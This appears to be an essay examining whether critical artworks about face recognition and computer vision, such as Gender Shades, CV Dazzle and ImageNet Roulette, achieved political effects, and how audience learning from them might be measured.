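Zach Blas made the last of his masks in 2014, and face recognition software has kept improving since. Grba, an artist and scholar, thinks most critical works about computer vision have a similar outcome. He grants that the successful ones raise public awareness, often with more charm than investigative journalism. But he finds few lasting political changes afterwards and sees the effects mostly in discussions among people who study art.

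### Why awareness might lead nowhere

Grba's explanation is partly about the audience. He says academics see and praise these works more than anyone else does, and they tend to agree with one another already. Other people can take the academic tone for aloofness and lose interest. Grba had made a similar complaint in *Lures of Engagement* (2022) about Anna Ridler's *Mosaic Virus* (2018), in which a program generates tulips that change with the price of Bitcoin. He thinks the comparison with the historical tulip mania works, but mainly for people who already know the arguments about Bitcoin.

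Grba (2022) also distrusts the corporate funding of AI art. *Deep Else* describes how the field grew with support from companies such as Google and OpenAI. The robot maker KUKA sponsored a dance and a concert that featured robots, and Grba regards both as marketing. Neither performance was intended as criticism. The worry is that critical artists will come to depend on the companies they criticise and soften what they say.

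Another concern is recuperation, in which an institution absorbs a critique and benefits from it. For example, an artist might show that a face detector misses people with dark skin. The company then adds darker faces to its training set, announces that it has listened, and sells the improved detector to the police force that already used the old one. It has gained a free product test and some good publicity, while the use the artist objected to continues. Grba credits the media theorists Geert Lovink and Ned Rossiter with the point that artists who openly identify a system's weaknesses invite this. He also worries that if companies took Jake Elwes's *Zizi Project* seriously, they might make their software handle queer faces more smoothly without addressing the older prejudice behind the problem.

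Grba thinks the theory behind tactical art also makes artists too accommodating. In Michel de Certeau's terms, Instagram has strategy because it sets its platform's rules, and its users have only tactics, such as using the platform in ways the company didn't plan. Joy Buolamwini used tactics when she recorded the companies' own website demonstrations mislabelling famous women. She needed no inside access, but the companies could have taken the demonstrations down the next day. Grba asks what artists give up when they agree to work within a system's rules instead of against them. He suspects that the technology industry is now powerful enough to exploit such artists and marginalise them at the same time.

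### Checking the causes against the cases

Grba discusses dozens of works as examples but doesn't measure their impact. He doesn't estimate how many led to a political result or how many should have. Most academic papers and newspaper investigations don't change a law either. If one critical artwork in fifty did, whether that was a good record would depend on how often petitions and reports succeed. Without such a comparison, his complaint may really be about how hard it is to change anything.

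The academic audience seems the weakest of his causes. *ImageNet Roulette* reached far beyond universities, but it probably didn't cause the deletion that made it famous. *Gender Shades* began as a master's thesis and a conference paper, yet it has the best claim to have changed a product. Engineers read conference papers, and some of them work for the companies that sell the software, so a small audience that can fix the software may be more useful than a huge one that can only share the work.

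Grba also suggests that some artists are critical because they were taught that criticism is good, rather than because of their own experience. That may be true of some, but Buolamwini started with a webcam that failed to track her face, and Nouf Aljowaysir started with software that misread pictures from which she had hoped to learn about her family.

The effect of sponsorship is harder to judge. Sivertsen and colleagues credit *Biometric Mirror* to a Microsoft research centre, yet visitors were still asked to imagine losing a job because of software like it. Timnit Gebru worked at Microsoft when she and Buolamwini published Microsoft's error rates. So people with ties to the industry can still criticise it. The more likely harm is that some projects never get a sponsor's funding, and nobody can find those by studying finished works.

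Recuperation does happen, as when companies repaired their products after *Gender Shades*. But this part of Grba's argument fits poorly with the rest, because a critique that leads a company to repair its product has had an effect. Grba's real objection is that it was the wrong effect, and whether he is right depends on whether one wants to correct the technology or refuse it.

After the repairs, the audit may also have contributed to the 2020 limits on police sales. Anyone who judged it at the end of 2019 would have missed that possible effect. Dismissing awareness early is risky because it can matter for years before anyone can connect it to a result.

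Taken too far, though, this defence would excuse any artwork, because a result might always come later. A fair test needs documentary evidence, such as a company announcement, a shareholder letter or a bill that names the work. Such evidence appeared within months of *Gender Shades*. When none has appeared after ten years, the simplest explanation is that the work had little political effect.

### Whether an artwork has to win

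Rita Raley, whose book *Tactical Media* (2009) supplied much of the field's theory, would object to judging the works this way. In Grba's summary, she considers complete victory neither attainable nor even desirable. Tactical works are short-lived and have to change as their targets change. Their effects add up slowly, as audience members later use the ideas and tools they picked up. Even a work that gives visitors very little to do can be useful, because it makes them notice how little influence they have over the real system. *The Normalizing Machine*, which doesn't accept "neither" as an answer, could be defended on these grounds.

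Grba presented these ideas in 2022 with some reservations. By 2024 he was more critical and called the word "tactical" too much of a hedge. He argues that these works make an ethical accusation, which people naturally hear as a call to act, or at least as implying one. An artist who makes that accusation can't then defend the work by saying it made the audience think. He adds that political action brings long-term change only if enough people adopt it or someone keeps it up.

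He is right that the accusation implies a demand. An artist who says that police searches ruin innocent people's lives is also saying somebody should stop them. But an artist isn't answerable for everyone who ignored the work, just as a witness who reports a crime hasn't failed because the police do nothing. It seems fairer to ask whether the demand is clear and reaches anyone who could meet it. Buolamwini told Congress which uses of face recognition she wanted halted, while visitors leave *Decisive Mirror* with no idea whom to complain to.

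Rafael Lozano-Hemmer's *Level of Confidence* fits neither theory. Its sales help pay for scholarships at the missing students' college, a modest but traceable benefit. That benefit came from selling art, although Grba lists the art market among the forces that neutralise critical work.

### From jewelled cameras to make-up

The Machine Vision Database, a catalogue from the University of Bergen in Norway, gives a broader view of artists' tactics. It describes 500 creative works, including novels, films and games. Of its 190 artworks, 36 involve hacking in a loose sense. These 36 works, dating from 2002 to 2020, are a small sample that leaves out activist projects nobody exhibited as art.

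In the early 2000s, the hackers in this group were interested only in surveillance cameras. Jill Magid decorated the cameras at Amsterdam's police headquarters with jewels in 2002 so that people would notice them. In 2008, the duo !Mediengruppe Bitnik helped people build simple video receivers and led them on walks through the city, where the receivers picked up pictures from security cameras.

From about 2010, artists turned to the software that interprets pictures, and many of their works were made to be worn. Adam Harvey's *CV Dazzle* (2010) used make-up and hairstyles to stop software from detecting a face. In 2013, Leo Selvaggio offered people masks of his face so that facial recognition systems would identify them as him. That same year, Simone C Niquille printed distorted pictures of celebrities on T-shirts to confuse Facebook's automatic tagging. Works that directly challenge biased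 software, such as Buolamwini's 2016 video about her white mask, came later.

The typical hack since 2010 helps one person avoid one program for a short time. Harvey designed the original *CV Dazzle* looks to defeat the Viola-Jones algorithm, then the most widely used face detector. Neural networks have since made that algorithm obsolete, and Harvey says every new look has to suit a particular program and face.

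The weakness the artist exposed went away when neural networks replaced the older detectors. They did so because they worked far better in general, and there is no sign that the make-up sped up the change, so the artwork may simply have gone out of date. Showing recuperation requires evidence that a company noticed an artwork and used it, which Grba rarely provides.

*CV Dazzle* has lasted better as an idea. People still post make-up tutorials based on it, although critics point out that make-up that hides a wearer from cameras makes her conspicuous to people on the street. They also object that this kind of resistance leaves individuals to protect themselves. Someone who can't go to work with a blue triangle painted on her cheek gets no protection, and the police keep their facial recognition system.

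Provocative works get a quicker response. In *Face to Facebook* (2010), Paolo Cirio and Alessandro Ludovico copied a million Facebook profiles, used software to sort 250,000 of the photographs by facial expression, and posted them on a fake dating site called Lovely Faces. The site was online for five days. According to Grba, the artists received several letters from Facebook's lawyers, 11 warnings of lawsuits and five death threats. These responses targeted the artists, and Grba doesn't mention any change in how Facebook handled faces.

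Ten years later, Cirio prepared *Capture*, a display of faces cropped from photographs of French police officers at protests. He presented it as the first step towards an app that would identify violent officers. France's interior minister demanded the work's removal, and it never went on show at the art centre Le Fresnoy as planned. Cirio also promoted a petition for a European ban on some uses of facial recognition, which gathered about 50,000 signatures.

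Signatures are better evidence of an artwork's effect than visitor numbers, because each one records an action. They don't show that the law changed, and the signers may already have made up their minds. *Capture* also opposed a French proposal to restrict pictures of police officers, which France later dropped. The work deserves little credit for that, since the proposal had many other opponents.

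### What visitors learn

There is little evidence even for the claim, which Grba accepts, that critical art raises awareness. *Experiential AI* (Hemment, Aylett and colleagues, 2019) proposed, as a hypothesis, that art could help people understand AI where technical explanations fall short. Four years later, *AI in the Public Eye* (Hemment, Currie and colleagues, 2023) still called this a hypothesis and noted that few systematic reviews look at what audiences take from AI art.

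Their own evidence comes from three online workshops in July and August 2020, in which Elwes, Ridler and the artist Caroline Sinders talked with engineers, social scientists and philosophers. The artists described several ways of teaching people about AI. Ridler takes and labels thousands of photographs by hand and exhibits them, so that visitors see the work behind a training set. Elwes adds pictures that an existing training set lacks. Sinders builds systems together with the people they affect. This shows what the artists intend, but no gallery visitors took part in the workshops.

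The workshops also suggest why learning from art is hard to measure. Ridler said that she explains algorithms more in her talks and writing than in the objects she shows, so a visitor who learns something may have learned it from a lecture. She also likes to leave 10 to 20% of a work for people to figure out, so two visitors could reach different conclusions and both have done what she wanted. A quiz would be an unfair test of such a work, although it would fairly test the claim that a work taught visitors how a classifier chooses its labels.

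Some researchers rely on their own interpretations of the artworks, as art critics do, and do not study audiences. Sivertsen and colleagues use this method to examine how nine AI artworks, including *ImageNet Roulette*, encourage people to interpret them in several ways. Grba uses it to criticise *Keep Smiling* (2022), an online job interview by Varvara Guljajeva and Mar Canet. An AI agent keeps asking the applicant to smile until the applicant fails and loses the job. Grba thinks the simple game makes automated hiring somewhat easier to tolerate, but confirming this would require asking players.

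Most experiments on audiences measure taste. In *The impact of exposure to generative AI art on aesthetic appreciation*, Malecki, Messingschlager and Appel (2025) randomly assigned 470 people in the United States to three groups. One group saw AI-generated pictures and was told that AI had made them. Another saw the same pictures credited to an invented human artist, and the third saw no art. People liked the pictures less when they thought AI had made them. Opinions of AI, including whether it has a mind and whether it threatens people, didn't differ significantly between the three groups.

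The sample was large enough to detect a difference of 0.29 standard deviations in most cases. If scores follow bell curves, a difference of that size means that a random member of one group outscores a random member of the other 58% of the time, compared with 50% if there is no difference. The experiment could easily have missed a smaller effect. The pictures also weren't meant to criticise anything, so a work that calls its visitors "wrongdoer" might have a stronger effect. Still, the experiment suggests that people can react to a picture without changing their minds about the technology behind it.

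Other surveys are less directly relevant. *What's Behind the Magic?* (2025) surveyed people at a live dance performance with AI visuals. Those who learned about the AI only after filling in the survey rated the visuals' artistic merit higher than those who knew beforehand. *Beauty Is Human* (2026) asked people to choose a favourite picture and guess who had made it. Among those with the lowest opinion of AI art, 37% chose an AI-made picture that they believed a person had made. These findings reflect prejudice against AI art as much as the art itself, and they don't show whether anyone learned that software can be biased.

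A study from outside art came closer to measuring what people learned. *Technical Understanding from IML Hands-on Experience* (2023) gave science museum visitors a quiz after they had tried out machine learning. Representatives of 63 groups answered, and the researchers analysed 61 of the responses. The respondents were between 7 and 49 years old, and 41 had never studied or built anything to do with AI. The researchers then interviewed eight groups about what they had understood. A gallery could do the same with very little money.

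Wouters and colleagues' study of *Biometric Mirror* is the most relevant study of an artwork, but it has no record of visitors' earlier opinions, so it can't show what they learned from the mirror. The best record for *ImageNet Roulette* is the collection of tweets that Li and colleagues sorted, and hardly any of those tried to explain the app's behaviour. The tweets give little reason to think that many people understood it, though plenty may have without saying so on Twitter.

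These studies questioned people during the experience or soon afterwards, so they don't show whether visitors remembered anything a month later, or whether they voted, complained or switched off a feature because of the experience.

A better study wouldn't be difficult to run. Researchers could ask a random half of the visitors on their way in whether an employer should be allowed to judge applicants from photographs, and ask the other half on their way out. With about 320 people in each half, they would have roughly a four in five chance of detecting a rise in opposition from 50% to 61%. *Biometric Mirror* recorded about that many complete sessions, so a single busy installation could supply enough people. The researchers could email everyone the same question three months later. Some wouldn't reply, and those who did would probably be the ones who cared most, but the study would still be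 far better than what exists now.

### Who could act, and what they did

A work can inform thousands of visitors and change nothing if none of them has any say over the system it criticises. The owner of a dataset can take it offline in an afternoon, but a visitor who objects to police searches has to persuade a police force or a parliament. In the table below, evidence is "strong" if the people who acted referred to the work or if it is clear how the work led to the change, and "weak" if little more than timing connects the two. "None" means that no change is on record, though the work may still have had some influence.

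| Work | Who could act | Documented change | Evidence that the work caused it |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Gender Shades* | Software companies | More accurate products | Fairly strong: two companies referred to it |
| *Gender Shades* | Software companies | Limits on police sales in 2020 | Weak: the protests explain the timing better |
| *AI, Ain't I a Woman?* | Lawmakers, companies | None separate from the audit's | – |
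| *Level of Confidence* | Mexican authorities, art buyers | Scholarships | Strong: sales of the work fund them |
| *Boogaloo Bias* | Police, lawmakers | None | – |
| *Salaf* and *Ana Min Wein?* | Developers, photo archives | None | – |
| *ImageNet Roulette* | The ImageNet team | Removal of 600,040 pictures | Weak: the work on it began earlier |
| *Training Humans* | Dataset owners | None | – |
| *MegaPixels* and Exposing.ai | Dataset owners | At least five datasets withdrawn | Moderate: plausible for most, but one owner gave another reason |
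| *The Normalizing Machine* | Employers, police | None | – |
| *Biometric Mirror* | Recruiters, software suppliers | Four companies expressed interest in using it or working with the team | Strong, but the opposite of its purpose |
| *Decisive Camera* and *Decisive Mirror* | Anyone who chooses labels | None | – |
| *in transitu* | Meta, Microsoft | Microsoft ended access it had left open by mistake | Strong: journalists asked about the artist's access |
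| *Facial Weaponization Suite* and *Face Cages* | Lawmakers, police | None | – |
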